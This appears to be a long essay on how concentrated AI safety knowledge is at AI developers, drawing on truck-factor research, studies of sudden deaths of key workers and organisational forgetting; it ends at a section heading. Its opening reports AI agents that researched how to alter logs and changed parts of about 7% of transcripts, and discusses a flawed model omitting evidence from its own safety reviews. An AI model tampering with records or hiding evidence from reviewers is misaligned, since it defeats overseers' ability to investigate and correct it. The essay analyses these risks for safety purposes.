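If the company relies on a model for its institutional knowledge, it will eventually ask that model whether anything in the next model's training was cause for concern. A model with a hidden flaw might leave out the evidence. An honest model could also leave it out by accident, for instance if it wrote the faulty reward code and misses the fault again when summarising that code. New Claude models have also learned from transcripts of older ones, so the model giving the assurance and the model being assessed might share a flaw.

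Anthropic has already taken a small step in this direction. Its August *Risk Report* includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's risk assessment. This is a reasonable way to get another opinion as long as people who know the evidence can judge Claude's comments, but the review would be circular if those people knew the evidence only from Claude.

One reply is to keep logs that the models cannot change. To investigate the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts METR's finding that the agents had researched how to alter or delete these records, and had changed parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out better ones that it had missed. The investigators also could not question the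 main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. A company that had relied on that model to hold its safety knowledge would have lost access to that knowledge just when investigators needed it.

Secure logs would stop a model from altering earlier records, but they would not make it record all its reasoning. They are also too long for people to read. Reuters reported that Anthropic's systems screened more than a billion agent actions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Even the blocked actions numbered more than 21,000, or nearly 700 a day, so staff must either sample them or ask another model for a summary.

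A second model can check the first, preferably one with a different training history. A model from another company would be safest in this respect, but few developers would let a rival's model read their training records. Staff could measure how much protection any second model adds by planting known faults in copies of old records, asking both models to find them, and counting how many both miss. If the two mostly missed the same faults, the second model would add little protection.

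People still have to plant the faults and recognise a wrong answer. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, which would help if they can work from the original logs as well as Claude's summaries. Its own staff also need to be able to work from the logs. Some of its engineers already do an occasional task without Claude to keep their skills sharp. A safety team could regularly choose a past release decision and reconstruct the reasons for it from the raw records without AI.

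## How concentrated the knowledge is: truck-factor measurements

People who want AI developers to train second experts usually assume that a handful of staff hold most of the safety knowledge. Critics doubt this because members of a large team read each other's code and check each other's results, so several may understand a subject even if everyone takes questions about it to the same person. Measuring how concentrated the knowledge is could settle the disagreement, which affects how much a developer should spend on deputies and documents.

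No AI developer appears to have published a measurement of how concentrated its safety knowledge is. But software researchers have for more than a decade estimated truck factors, the smallest number of people whose departure would stall a project. They mostly study open-source software, because its complete history is public.

### From a history of changes to a number

Programmers keep their code in a version control system, which stores each set of changes, called a commit, with the name of the person who made it. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, used these histories to estimate who could maintain each file. Their program lists a project's source files, leaves out code copied from other projects, and merges accounts that seem to belong to the same person. It then calculates each developer's degree of authorship (DOA) for each file:

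DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number everyone else has made. Because of the logarithm, the first few changes by other people lower the score more than later ones. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software.

A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. Suppose one person creates a file and changes it five times, a colleague changes it 12 times, and a third person changes it once. Their scores are 4.36, 4.64 and 2.53, so only the first two count as authors. The third person wouldn't count even if their one change stopped reward code from reading a model's chain of thought.

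The program next removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until more than half of the files have no author left. The truck factor is the number of developers it has removed. Avelino and colleagues assumed that a project in this state would face serious delays or probably end.

Removing the most prolific author first can overstate the truck factor, because losing a smaller group of less prolific authors might leave more files without an author. Checking every possible group would avoid this but takes too long for large projects. Other researchers tried an earlier method of this kind on 35 projects, and it finished on only one, which had 21 contributors. A safety team of 20 has only about a million possible groups, which a computer can check quickly.

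### Results from open-source projects

Avelino and colleagues applied their method to 133 popular projects on GitHub. Forty-five projects had a truck factor of one and another 42 had a truck factor of two, so 65% depended on one or two people. The Linux kernel had the highest truck factor, at 57. In the median project, only 23% of the developers counted as an author of any file.

The researchers then asked the projects' developers whether the results were right. They received answers from 67 projects and kept the 62 in which at least one of the ten most active contributors had replied. Among the clear answers, 84% agreed at least partly that the program had named the main developers. Only 53% agreed at least partly that the project would be in trouble without them. Developers of 27 projects disagreed, and most of them said other people could take over.

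The method was better at identifying who had written the code than at predicting whether anyone else could manage it. This supports the critics to some extent, although developers have a stake in their project's reputation and may be too optimistic. Open-source projects can also recruit from the many outsiders who have already read the code. An AI developer's training history is secret, so any replacement who already knows it has to come from inside the company.

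The results also depend heavily on what researchers count. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Apple computers, had a truck factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues included the thousands of short installation recipes that volunteers had contributed, but only two when they left the recipes out. They put the truck factor of Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, at nine. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, used a different formula for expertise and got 455. Rails may have changed in the years between the two measurements, but the difference in method probably explains much of the fiftyfold increase.

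### A worked example

The same calculation works for any list of things a team has to know. Suppose a safety team depends on ten items of knowledge, such as what a data filter removed or why a deception test gives false alarms. Ana knows items 1 to 6, Ben knows 5 to 8, Chloe knows 8 to 10, and Dev knows 9 and 10.

Ana knows the most, so the calculation removes her first. Only she knows items 1 to 4, so the team loses them. Ben knows the most of those who remain, and without him the team also loses items 5, 6 and 7. The team has then lost seven of the ten items, which is more than half, so the truck factor is two.

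But the team could lose something important long before that. Only one person knows each of items 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. If Ana resigns, the team loses its knowledge of four of them, and the truck factor of two doesn't reflect this.

If Dev learns items 1 to 4, the team can lose Ana without losing any item. If Dev also leaves, the team loses items 1 to 4, but the loss passes half only when Ben leaves too. The truck factor has risen to three, and only item 7 still depends on one person.

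Financial risk methods give a fuller picture because they also account for how likely each loss is. Banks use them to estimate how large a loss they should expect to exceed only rarely, and the average loss when they do exceed it. In 2016 Peter Rigby and colleagues applied these methods to source files that nobody was left to maintain, in the Chrome web browser and in a project at Avaya, a telecommunications company. *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, as described in Wilson (2021), found that a project could suffer more than three times its expected loss, and in some simulations more than five times. It also concluded that simple truck factors exaggerate the danger.

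A truck factor exaggerates the risk because it describes the worst possible set of departures, and people rarely leave in that combination. Rigby's team suggested the name "Airplane Factor" for large projects, since only something like a plane crash would remove so many key people at once. The objection is weaker for small teams, because two departures are enough to do serious damage and close colleagues sometimes leave together.

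An item is lost when everyone who knows it has left. If each member of Ana's team has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others, the risks of loss are as follows.

| | At first | After Dev learns items 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Truck factor | 2 | 3 |
| Items that only one person knows | 5 | 1 |
| Average number of items lost in a year | 1.2 | 0.56 |
| Chance of losing at least one item | 39% | 26% |
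| Chance of losing more than half | 5% | 1% |

Teaching Dev four items more than halves the average loss. Most of the remaining risk comes from item 7, which the team will lose if Ben leaves. The team can accept this if item 7 is unimportant, but if it is the only check that keeps reward code away from the chain of thought, Ben should teach it to someone this week, whatever the truck factor is.

### How accurate the estimates are

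*A Comparison of Three Algorithms for Computing Truck Factors* (Ferreira, Valente and Ferreira, 2017) tested three methods on 35 open-source projects whose main developers had confirmed or supplied a truck factor. Avelino's method was exactly right for 71% of the projects, and a method by Valerio Cosentino and colleagues for 69%. The third method, adapted from Rigby's work, was right for only 34%. It draws 1,000 random groups of contributors of each size, but a project with 230 contributors has more than 113 million possible groups of four, so it can easily miss the key developers.

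The 71% figure probably overstates the accuracy of Avelino's method. For 20 of the 35 projects, the "true" number came from developers who had seen the method's estimate and agreed with it. The method got about 25 projects right in total, so it got about five of the other 15 right, or a third. That rate understates its accuracy, since seven of those 15 were in the sample because their developers had corrected the method's estimate. The real accuracy is probably somewhere between a third and 71%.

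Avelino's method was also less accurate for projects that depended on more people. It was right for all 20 projects with a truck factor of one, but for only four of the 13 with a truck factor between two and five. Commit histories can therefore help identify a project that depends on a single author, but they are less useful for a large organisation where several people share the key knowledge.

The rule that a project fails when it loses half of its files is open to question too. Ferreira and colleagues tried cut-offs from 10% to 100%, and 50% matched the developers' numbers best. But many of those numbers had started as estimates that used the 50% rule, so the test favoured it. When Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues asked engineers for *Bus Factor In Practice* (2022), most thought that a project would be in trouble before it had lost 20% of its files. With a 20% cut-off, Ana's team starts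 with a truck factor of one, because it loses 40% of its items when she leaves.

The same survey of 269 engineers gives some support to the view that concentration is common. In the previous year, 63% had worked on at least one project that they felt was at high risk of having nobody left who understood it. They rated this the most important of seven problems that software teams face, ahead of poor documentation and unclear responsibility. Only 19% had ever been told the truck factor of a project they worked on. People who worry about the subject may have been more likely to answer the survey, so the 63% could be too high.

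### People and items that commits miss

A senior engineer may write almost no code but review everyone else's and settle difficult questions in meetings. An estimate based on commits would give this person little weight. Ferreira and colleagues found such a case in Symfony, a toolkit for web developers. One of its 15 key people ranked only 22nd by commits but was well known for proposing changes that drew hundreds of comments.

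This problem is likely to be worse in AI safety work. Someone who reads transcripts and decides whether a monitor's warning is real may never change a file. The same is true of someone who advises on whether a model is safe to release, or who remembers why the company distrusted an earlier test.

Jabrayilzade and colleagues tried to include such people by adding code reviews and meetings to the calculation, and compared the results with estimates from engineers at the software company JetBrains. Over 13 projects, their method was off by an average of 5.46 people, slightly better than Avelino's 5.80. Engineers had named the key people in eight of the projects. In seven of these, the two methods picked the same people, mainly because there was little code-review data, and found only 39% of those the engineers had named. The comparison was therefore a weak test of whether reviews reveal expertise.

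More recent work leaves commits out altogether. Butler, O'Keeffe and Dash, in *Measuring Software Resilience Using Socially Aware Truck Factor Estimation*, used GitHub discussions to map who reviews whose work, who assigns tasks to whom and who comments on whose proposals. Developers with the most connections count as key people. On open-source projects from the earlier studies, this 2025 method was the best of the four they compared at naming the key people, with a median F1 score of 0.8. (An F1 score is 1 only if a method names every key person and nobody else.)

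The method was less accurate at estimating the truck factor itself. Its average error was 34% of the true figure, against 31% for Avelino's method. But for projects with two to five key people, its error was smaller, at 35% against 43%. An AI developer could therefore use its internal messages and reviews to make a quick first guess at its key people.

A map of conversations shows whom people consult, but they may be consulting the wrong person. A map of NASA's discussions before the loss of Columbia would probably have marked Calvin Schomburg as a key expert on the foam strike, although the damaged part was outside his speciality.

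Most of these methods also give every file equal weight. Some developers who replied to Avelino and colleagues objected that a project can survive losing many minor features but not losing its core. Engineers in the JetBrains study pointed out that a large project can stall when nobody understands a single critical module. For a safety team, the critical code might be a ten-line program that halts a training run.

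Newer tools show more detail. *Knowledge Islands* (Cury and Avelino, 2024) describes one that calculates a truck factor for each folder and file and scores each file's importance. *Bus Factor Explorer* (Klimov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2024) presents one that lets a manager remove named people from a project and see which parts would suffer. A manager could use it to see what would happen if Ana and Ben left together, without assuming that all ten items matter equally.

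Both tools would still need changes to suit safety work. Knowledge Islands bases a file's importance on how much expertise its contributors have built up, so a short safety check written once and never changed would score low. Bus Factor Explorer ignores commits made more than a year and a half before a project's latest one, to leave out people who are no longer active. That could also exclude someone who built an early monitor and then moved to other work in the same company, even if nobody else remembers why it was designed that way.

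### AI software, and software written by AI

The closest published measurements to an AI developer's own work are of public software for building models. In *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects*, Osborne (2024) found the smallest number of people who together had made half of the commits to each of three widely used libraries: 43 for PyTorch, 78 for TensorFlow and five for Transformers. Counting lines of code instead of commits gave 22, 34 and four.

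These numbers show that concentration can differ greatly between similar projects. The choice of method matters here too, because Cury and Avelino's expertise formula put TensorFlow's truck factor at 149. None of the figures covers the private code that companies use to train and test their leading models, or the judgement of the people who interpret the results.

AI-written code poses a further problem for all methods based on commits. Cury and Avelino looked for code that programmers had copied from ChatGPT into public projects, and put the average share of copied code at 39%. They then recalculated the truck factors of 24 popular projects as if AI had written 39% of the lines people had added to some of the files. They did this five times for each project, with between 10% and 50% of the files affected. Of the 120 new estimates, 86 were lower than the original, typically by two people,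 one was higher, and 33 were unchanged. TensorFlow's truck factor fell from 149 to 144 when half of the files were affected, while that of AutoGPT, an early program for running AI agents, stayed at six.

These changes are small partly because the formula uses the logarithm of lines added. A developer's score for a file includes the term 0.232 × ln(1 + lines added), so removing 39% of the lines lowers it by only about 0.11. Removing 90% would lower a typical score of 2.8 by about 0.53, so a developer who let AI write nine-tenths of a file would still get most of the credit for understanding it. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, a truck factor based on commits might mainly show who approved Claude's work.

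Wheeler (2026) argues in *The Substrate Collapse* that no adjustment to the formula can solve this. In the past, someone who added a substantial piece of code usually had to understand it, at least for a while. Someone who accepts an AI agent's code may understand all of it, part of it or none, and the commit looks the same in each case. Wheeler concludes that researchers should test understanding directly instead of inferring it from authorship.

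Wheeler is right that a commit doesn't prove what a particular person knows, but goes too far in calling truck factors for such code meaningless. An engineer who has approved 200 changes to a monitor probably knows more about it than one who has never opened it. Measuring how much more would take experiments, and Wheeler presents no new data. The paper predicts that teams with a high truck factor but poor understanding will take longer to fix unfamiliar faults, and that their first attempts will fail more often. This is testable in principle, but nobody can check it yet because researchers have no good way to measure what a whole team understands.

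### What an AI developer could measure

A single safety team could make a rough attempt without waiting for such a method. It would start by listing what people need to know about a model, including each major training run, the reward code, the main evaluations, the monitors and the tools for studying the model's internals. Each item would need to be narrow enough to test, such as "can say what text the honesty reward takes as input, and why". "Knows the reward code" is too broad, because a person may understand how the code scores office tasks and know nothing about how it scores honesty.

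The team would then test people on the items. Wheeler suggests that people show they understand a system when they can predict what it will do with new inputs, find where a change belongs, distinguish essential from incidental behaviour, and explain the reasons for a design. For reward code, a person could read two transcripts and predict which would score higher before running the code. For an evaluation, they could look for a flaw that a colleague had planted. For a training run, they could explain why the team went back to an earlier checkpoint. For a tool that translates internal activity into text, they could pick out the translations that need checking by another method.

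Each person should take the test with the written records but without help from the usual expert. If a newcomer can pass using the records, the item no longer depends on whoever wrote them. Some people should also take the test without AI assistance. If they fail without AI and pass with it, the company's backup for that item is the AI system.

The testing need not take much staff time. With 200 items, three people tested on each and half an hour per test, it would take 300 hours, or about eight weeks of one person's time. Writing good tests would take longer, and the experts would have to do much of it. A team could start with the 20 items whose loss would do the most harm.

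The most useful result would be a list of the critical items that fewer than two people understand. Managers could use it to decide what to fix first, which they can't do with an overall truck factor. But the names on it would be sensitive, because a rival could use them to decide whom to hire and a thief could use them to decide whose laptop to steal. Engineers in the JetBrains study also worried that people on such a list might come to feel irreplaceable, and that their colleagues might feel undervalued. A developer could avoid most of these problems by keeping the names private and publishing only the share of critical items that depend on one person.

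This exercise could not measure everything. Wheeler notes that people can pass a test of understanding without having it, as students sometimes do. Two people could both pass and still share a mistake, particularly if one trained the other. Tests of judgement are also harder to mark than tests of fact. A team could use past cases where it later learned the right answer, but the next model may fail in a way unlike any of them.

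A team also cannot list an item that nobody has thought of. Apparently no one at Anthropic knew that reward code was reading Claude's chain of thought while it was happening, so the truck factor for that fact was effectively zero. A list drawn up at the time might have included the rule against training on the chain of thought, and dozens of people would have passed a test on that rule. The team would need to add items after each incident and ask outsiders to look for gaps.

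### What outsiders can see

No developer has published results like these, so outsiders have to rely on cruder evidence, mainly estimates of how many people work on safety. The often-repeated figure of about 373 comes from a Bloomberg opinion column published in March. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) said the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called the underlying count a rough estimate. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, the 373 worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up about 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000.

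Mentat points out that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety" could mean several different jobs. The total may or may not include researchers who study deception in models, staff who remove abusive users, and people who write policy. It may also leave out engineers who fix reward code as part of general training work, although some of them probably know more about a model's history than most of the safety staff.

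Even an exact headcount would not show how concentrated the knowledge is. OpenAI reportedly had about 200 safety staff. If they divided their work among 40 subjects, each subject would have five people on average, but a given subject might have only one person who understood it well. A large team can have several experts in each subject, though managers have to arrange this.

A very small headcount is more informative, because a team's truck factor cannot be larger than the team. An article on the website of Encode, an AI policy group, describes a letter citing a Washington Post report that xAI had "two or three" people working on safety as of January. If that was correct, and if engineers elsewhere in the company did not have the same knowledge, xAI could have lost all of it through two or three resignations.

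Company filings contain even less detail. Publicly traded American companies must describe the main risks to their business, and many list the loss of key staff. Meta has for years named Mark Zuckerberg in its annual reports as someone it depends on, and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, warns that it relies on highly skilled employees. These passages cover executives and technical staff in general, so an investor cannot learn from them how many people could explain why a model passed its safety tests.

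## How organisations fare when key people leave: studies outside AI

A truck factor of one is dangerous only if losing that person would do real harm, and researchers disagree about how much harm to expect. Some think the harm lasts, because some of the expert's knowledge is lost for good and colleagues do worse work for years. Others think the organisation pays to recruit and train a replacement, loses some months, and then carries on much as before.

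No published study appears to have measured how losing key staff affects an AI developer, but researchers have studied such losses in software projects, small firms, laboratories, shipyards and factories. The results are mixed, partly because a firm can recover from losing an expert even when the loss still hurts the people who worked most closely with that expert.

### Software projects that lost their core developers

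The most direct test of the truck factor is to find projects that lost all their key developers. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, searched for such cases in the histories of 1,932 popular GitHub projects. They calculated each project's truck factor once a year, and treated a developer as gone if that person's last commit came at least a year before the project's latest one. They found that 315 projects, or 16%, had at some point lost all their key developers. Two-thirds of these losses happened in projects that had only one key developer.

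Of the 315 projects, 128 (41%) recovered, meaning that at least one new person did enough of the work to count as a key developer. One newcomer to the role was enough in 86% of the recoveries, and 64% of the recoveries began within a year of the loss. Nobody took over the main body of the code in the other 187 projects, though minor contributors kept making changes to some of them.

In just over half of the recoveries, the new key developers had all contributed to the project before the loss. Thirty-three developers who had rescued projects answered a survey, and their most common reason for stepping in was that they used the software themselves. The most common obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the main copy of the code, sometimes because the people who could grant it had disappeared. A company can easily avoid the permission problem by giving a deputy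 the necessary access in advance.

Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, many of them much less popular, and got bleaker results. About 90% had lost all their key developers at least once, and only 27% of those ever attracted a new one. The full title calls it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue, which is hard to reconcile with such a low recovery rate.

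Some of the gap between 16% and 90% comes from the choice of projects, since Avelino and colleagues started from the 500 most popular in each of six groups of programming languages. The definitions probably matter too. Avelino and colleagues measured a developer's absence against the project's latest commit, so a project where everybody stopped work at once did not count as a loss. Nourry and colleagues seem to have counted anyone who was inactive for a year, which would include developers who were taking a break or whose projects had ended. Surviving projects were younger than the others in Avelino and colleagues' study but older in Nourry and colleagues', so a project's age is a poor guide to its chances of recovery.

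These recovery rates are probably too pessimistic for an AI developer. A company can pay somebody to take over, whereas volunteers have no obligation to a project, and two of the rescuers said that company backing made the question less relevant to their projects. But these studies count a project as recovered once somebody is doing a large share of the work again, even if that person doesn't know why their predecessors wrote the code as they did.

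### Why researchers study sudden deaths

Most research on departures has trouble separating cause from effect, because people often leave organisations that are already failing. If a project loses its users, then its main developer, and then shuts down, the decline may have caused the departure. Studies can also underestimate the harm of losing key people, because some companies improve after pushing out somebody who did poor work.

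Studies of sudden deaths avoid much of this problem, since someone who dies in an accident did not leave because the firm was in trouble. A sudden death also leaves no time for a handover, and colleagues cannot ask the person questions afterwards. *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022) points out that a move to another employer is a less clear-cut loss, because knowledge often continues to pass between former colleagues. A death therefore probably does more damage than a resignation with a month's notice.

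Researchers compare people or firms that suffered a death with similar ones that did not. Suppose scientists who lost a colleague go from 10 papers a year to 9.5, while similar scientists who lost nobody go from 10 to 10.3. The estimated effect of the death is a loss of 0.8 papers a year, because the first group would presumably also have risen to 10.3 without it.

In the largest study of this kind, *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) used German social security records to examine 33,983 deaths at firms with 3 to 30 full-time staff. They included only full-time workers under 65 with no hospital stay or long sick leave in the previous five years. They matched each worker who died with a living worker of the same age, sex and education level, with similar earnings, at another firm of the same size.

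The firms' headcount recovered quickly. On average, they were short by a third of a worker in the first year after the death and by about an eighth of a worker in the second. From the third year, the shortfall was too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the loss would have happened anyway, because roughly four in ten of the comparison workers had left their firms within five years.

Remaining workers' pay rose by about 0.6% in the year after a colleague's death, with the clearest increase among people in the same occupation, and they became slightly more likely to stay at the firm. Over five years the extra pay came to about €4,241 per firm, or 13% of what the dead worker had earned in a year. These raises suggest that the workers who died were not easy to replace, since a firm that could easily hire somebody just as good would have no reason to pay its remaining staff more.

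Jäger and colleagues used these reactions to estimate that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of a year's salary, depending on the assumptions in their model. Surveys of employers usually put the cost of hiring and training at around one month's pay. The surveys leave out the cost of having a less experienced person in the job and of persuading everyone else to stay.

When a manager or a highly skilled specialist died, however, the pay of colleagues in other occupations tended to fall, although the estimates are imprecise. This suggests that these colleagues had become less useful without the person who died. An engineer who builds evaluations might depend on a specialist in a model's internals in the same way.

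The study only partly supports the view that losing key people does temporary harm. It lacked suitable data on revenue or productivity, so it could not show whether the replacements did the job as well as the workers who had died. Most of those workers had also trained through apprenticeships, which give many people similar skills, so they were probably easier to replace than an AI developer's specialists.

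### Losing a close colleague

Losing an expert may continue to harm the work of their closest colleagues even after the firm fills the post. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, looked for this effect among eminent life scientists in the United States. From a list of 10,349, they identified 248 who died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They kept the 112 whose deaths were sudden and unexpected, and followed 5,267 of these scientists' co-authors at medical schools. They adjusted for quality by giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

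After a star scientist died, their co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8% compared with that of similar scientists, and it did not recover. The drop became statistically clear only three or four years after the death. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that co-authors needed time to use up the star's last ideas, and that some felt the loss only when they next applied for a grant.

The average star had 47 co-authors. If the fall of 5 to 8% applied about equally to all of them, the group lost the equivalent of two to four members' output, in addition to the star's own future work.

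The fall was steepest among scientists whose research was closest to the star's, and Azoulay and colleagues concluded that these scientists had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas. Unfinished joint projects explain little of the fall, since the average co-author had last published with the star about nine years before the death. Lost connections do not seem to explain it either, because co-authors of stars with close ties to the main funding agency did no worse than others.

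*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) found that losing a collaborator had a lasting effect among inventors in general, so the result for star scientists may also apply to ordinary technical staff. The study linked American patents to tax records and identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. Eight years after the death, their co-inventors were earning 4% less than comparable inventors, and the co-inventors' patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down by 15%. Most of that fall came from patents they would otherwise have made with the inventor who died.

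Staff at the dead inventor's employer who had never shared a patent with the inventor showed no comparable loss. Jaravel and colleagues therefore ruled out general disruption of the firm as the main cause. They attributed the damage to the loss of "team-specific capital", meaning skills, experience and knowledge that are useful only with a particular partner. The evidence suggested that this capital builds up over successive joint projects, rather than depending on whether two people suit each other from the start. It resembles the shared memory of the couples that Wegner and colleagues tested.

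If safety teams work the same way, a developer that hires an equally talented evaluator has replaced only part of what it lost. The new evaluator also needs to do several projects with the remaining staff. A deputy who has already worked with the team would save some of the time this takes.

Employers can apparently make up for some of the loss when a key person dies. Poege and colleagues studied 845 unexpected deaths among inventors in Germany and, like Jaravel and colleagues, found that the surviving collaborators became less productive. But there was no such decline among collaborators who had the same employer as the inventor who died. These collaborators were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave.

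According to Poege and colleagues, the employer urgently needed somebody to fill the gap, so the remaining inventors were in a strong position to ask for resources and better conditions. The promotions came before any difference in productivity appeared, so they were not just a reward for better work. With only 845 deaths, the study could have missed a modest decline among the employer's own staff. Still, the finding is the most encouraging of these for a company, and it gives managers a reason to look after the expert's closest colleagues in the months after a departure.

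### How fast organisations forget

Organisations can also lose knowledge gradually. Economists study this with the learning curve, which describes how the labour needed to make each ship or aircraft falls as a factory gains experience. If some of the experience fades, the labour requirement rises again. Researchers call this fading knowledge depreciation, and they often model it like this:

experience now = (1 − d) × experience last month + this month's output

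In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied the records of American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. They estimated that the shipyards lost about 25% of their experience each month. Ten years later, Lanier Benkard estimated a monthly loss of about 4% for the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, an airliner whose production fell from around 40 a year to fewer than ten in the late 1970s before partly recovering.

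The difference between 25% and 4% is larger than it looks because the loss compounds. Suppose that each doubling of a factory's experience reduces the labour needed per unit by 20%, so labour is proportional to experience^−0.32. If production stops for a year, the results are as follows.

| Experience lost each month | Experience left after a year | Labour needed for the next unit |
|---|---|---|
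| 25% | 3% | three times as much |
| 4% | 61% | 17% more |
| None | 100% | the same |

Depreciation also limits how much experience a busy factory can build up. At a steady rate of production, the total levels off at 1/d months of output, where d is the share of experience lost each month. That is four months' worth if d is 25% and 25 months' worth if it is 4%. At 25%, a shipyard open for ten years would have hardly more usable experience than one open for a year.

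The shipyard estimate is difficult to believe and has not held up well. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, assembled better data from original documents in the US National Archives and accounted for changes in what each yard was building. The resulting rate of forgetting was much lower and "may well be zero". When a yard switches to a more complicated ship, each one takes more hours to build, which can look like forgetting if a study doesn't account for the switch.

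Economists disagree about how much forgetting matters. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*, some believe it does substantial damage to companies and even whole economies, for instance when firms cut production in a recession and lose institutional memory.

Organisations can forget when people leave, but also when people who stay get out of practice. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated these two causes using data on ambulance companies and their workers, and found that sizable skill decay contributed to the forgetting. A developer could therefore keep all its experts and still lose some of their ability, for example if its best reader of transcripts were promoted and no longer had time to read any.

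The best evidence that knowledge can outlast the people who acquired it comes from a 2013 study of an American car maker's assembly plant by Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson. Defects per car fell by about 70% in the first eight weeks of a new model year. The plant then added a second shift, whose workers had not been on the line during those weeks. The new shift's defect rate started close to the level that the first shift had reached by then. If the lessons had existed only in the first shift's heads, the new workers should have repeated many of the early mistakes.

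The three economists concluded that workers had been essential to discovering the problems, but that most of what they learned had become part of the plant's equipment and procedures. The plant recorded the defects in each car and used the records to correct their causes. Once somebody had adjusted a machine or changed an instruction, the next worker benefited without knowing why the change had been made.

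Some AI safety work could be like this, such as an automatic test for whether reward code reads the chain of thought. But managers at the car plant could count defects and knew within weeks whether a correction had worked. A safety team seldom has such a record of its own mistakes. The car plant is therefore better evidence for turning known checks into tools than for expecting an organisation to retain an expert's judgement.

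### When turnover helps

Unlike the studies of deaths, which concern the loss of particular people, other research compares whole organisations with higher and lower turnover. It generally finds only a weak link between turnover and performance. In a 2013 meta-analysis, which combined the results of many earlier studies, Tae-Youn Park and Jason Shaw found an average correlation of −0.15, meaning that differences in turnover account for about 2% of the variation in performance (0.15² ≈ 0.02). For dismissals alone, the correlation was close to zero. Another 2013 meta-analysis, by Julie Hancock and colleagues, found an overall correlation of −0.03.

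These averages are little help in judging key-person dependence. They count departures without regard to what each person knew, so a team that loses its only expert on reward code can have the same turnover rate as one that loses a new recruit. Poor performance can also drive people away, which makes it hard to tell whether departures caused the poor performance or resulted from it. Studies of deaths avoid this problem.

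Some turnover may even be useful. The organisation theorist James March explored this possibility in a 1991 computer simulation. In it, an organisation holds official beliefs about the world, some of them wrong, and its members have their own. In each round, members may adopt the official beliefs, and the official beliefs may change to match those of the members who are right more often than the organisation is.

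If members conform quickly, they soon all agree, and any remaining mistakes become permanent because nobody is left to contradict them. March found that in that case, replacing a moderate number of members each round could improve the official beliefs. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of them were right where the organisation was wrong. With too much turnover, people left before the organisation could learn much from them. Turnover was especially valuable when the facts kept changing, as they do for anyone who assesses a new AI model every few months.

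March's organisation was imaginary, but something similar seems to happen in science. Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) quotes a later study by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin of what happened to a star scientist's field after the star died. The star's collaborators published much less in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8% more on average, and their additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Many of these papers came from people who had not been active in the field before. The researchers suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star.

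Losing an expert can therefore harm the expert's colleagues but help the field. An AI developer would benefit in this way if a departing expert had been wrong about something and colleagues had been too respectful to object. But a scientific field can draw on thousands of outsiders, whereas few people outside a company know enough about its unpublished training methods to correct its mistakes. The company could also get much of the benefit without losing anyone, by having independent reviewers check the expert's work.

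### What carries over to AI safety

Almost all these studies measure routine activity, such as commits, headcount, papers, patents or hours per ship. Much of a safety team's value lies in catching the occasional dangerous fault before a model is released. A team could lose its best evaluator and still produce as many reports as before, on time and in the same format, while missing more of these faults.

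An invented example shows how a year without a missed fault could mislead managers. Suppose that a team assesses ten models and major updates a year, and that an expert's departure raises the chance of missing a serious fault from 1% to 3% in each assessment. The risk per assessment triples, but the chance of getting through the next year without missing a serious fault falls only from 90% to 74%. In about three years out of four, managers would see nothing wrong and could reasonably, but mistakenly, conclude that the expert had been easy to replace.

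Researchers could not easily detect the change either. To distinguish a yearly failure rate of 10% from one of 26% by the usual statistical standards, they would need to observe about 80 company-years after such a departure and another 80 without one. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models. The studies of deaths followed thousands of cases, or at least hundreds of colleagues, and AI safety teams will not provide data on that scale.

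If a safety team's judgement declined after a resignation as slowly as the output of the star scientists' co-authors did, an AI developer might release a dozen models before anybody could see the trend. The decline might be faster in AI, where knowledge goes out of date sooner. In either case, a developer that checks only whether work is continuing a few months after the resignation would probably miss it.

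UT Austin's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) lists both employee turnover and a long period without serious errors as causes of forgetting. In a safety team, the two could easily reinforce each other. The people who remember the last serious incident leave, and their successors, who have never seen one, find it harder to argue for delaying a launch.

According to Avelino and colleagues, a single developer maintained OpenSSL, an encryption library on which two-thirds of web servers relied, until 2014. That year, researchers discovered Heartbleed, a bug in the library that affected millions of sites. A second maintainer might have missed the bug too. OpenSSL's key developer had not left and most of the web used the library, so a study of abandoned projects would have counted it as healthy.

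## What departures from AI safety teams since 2024 show

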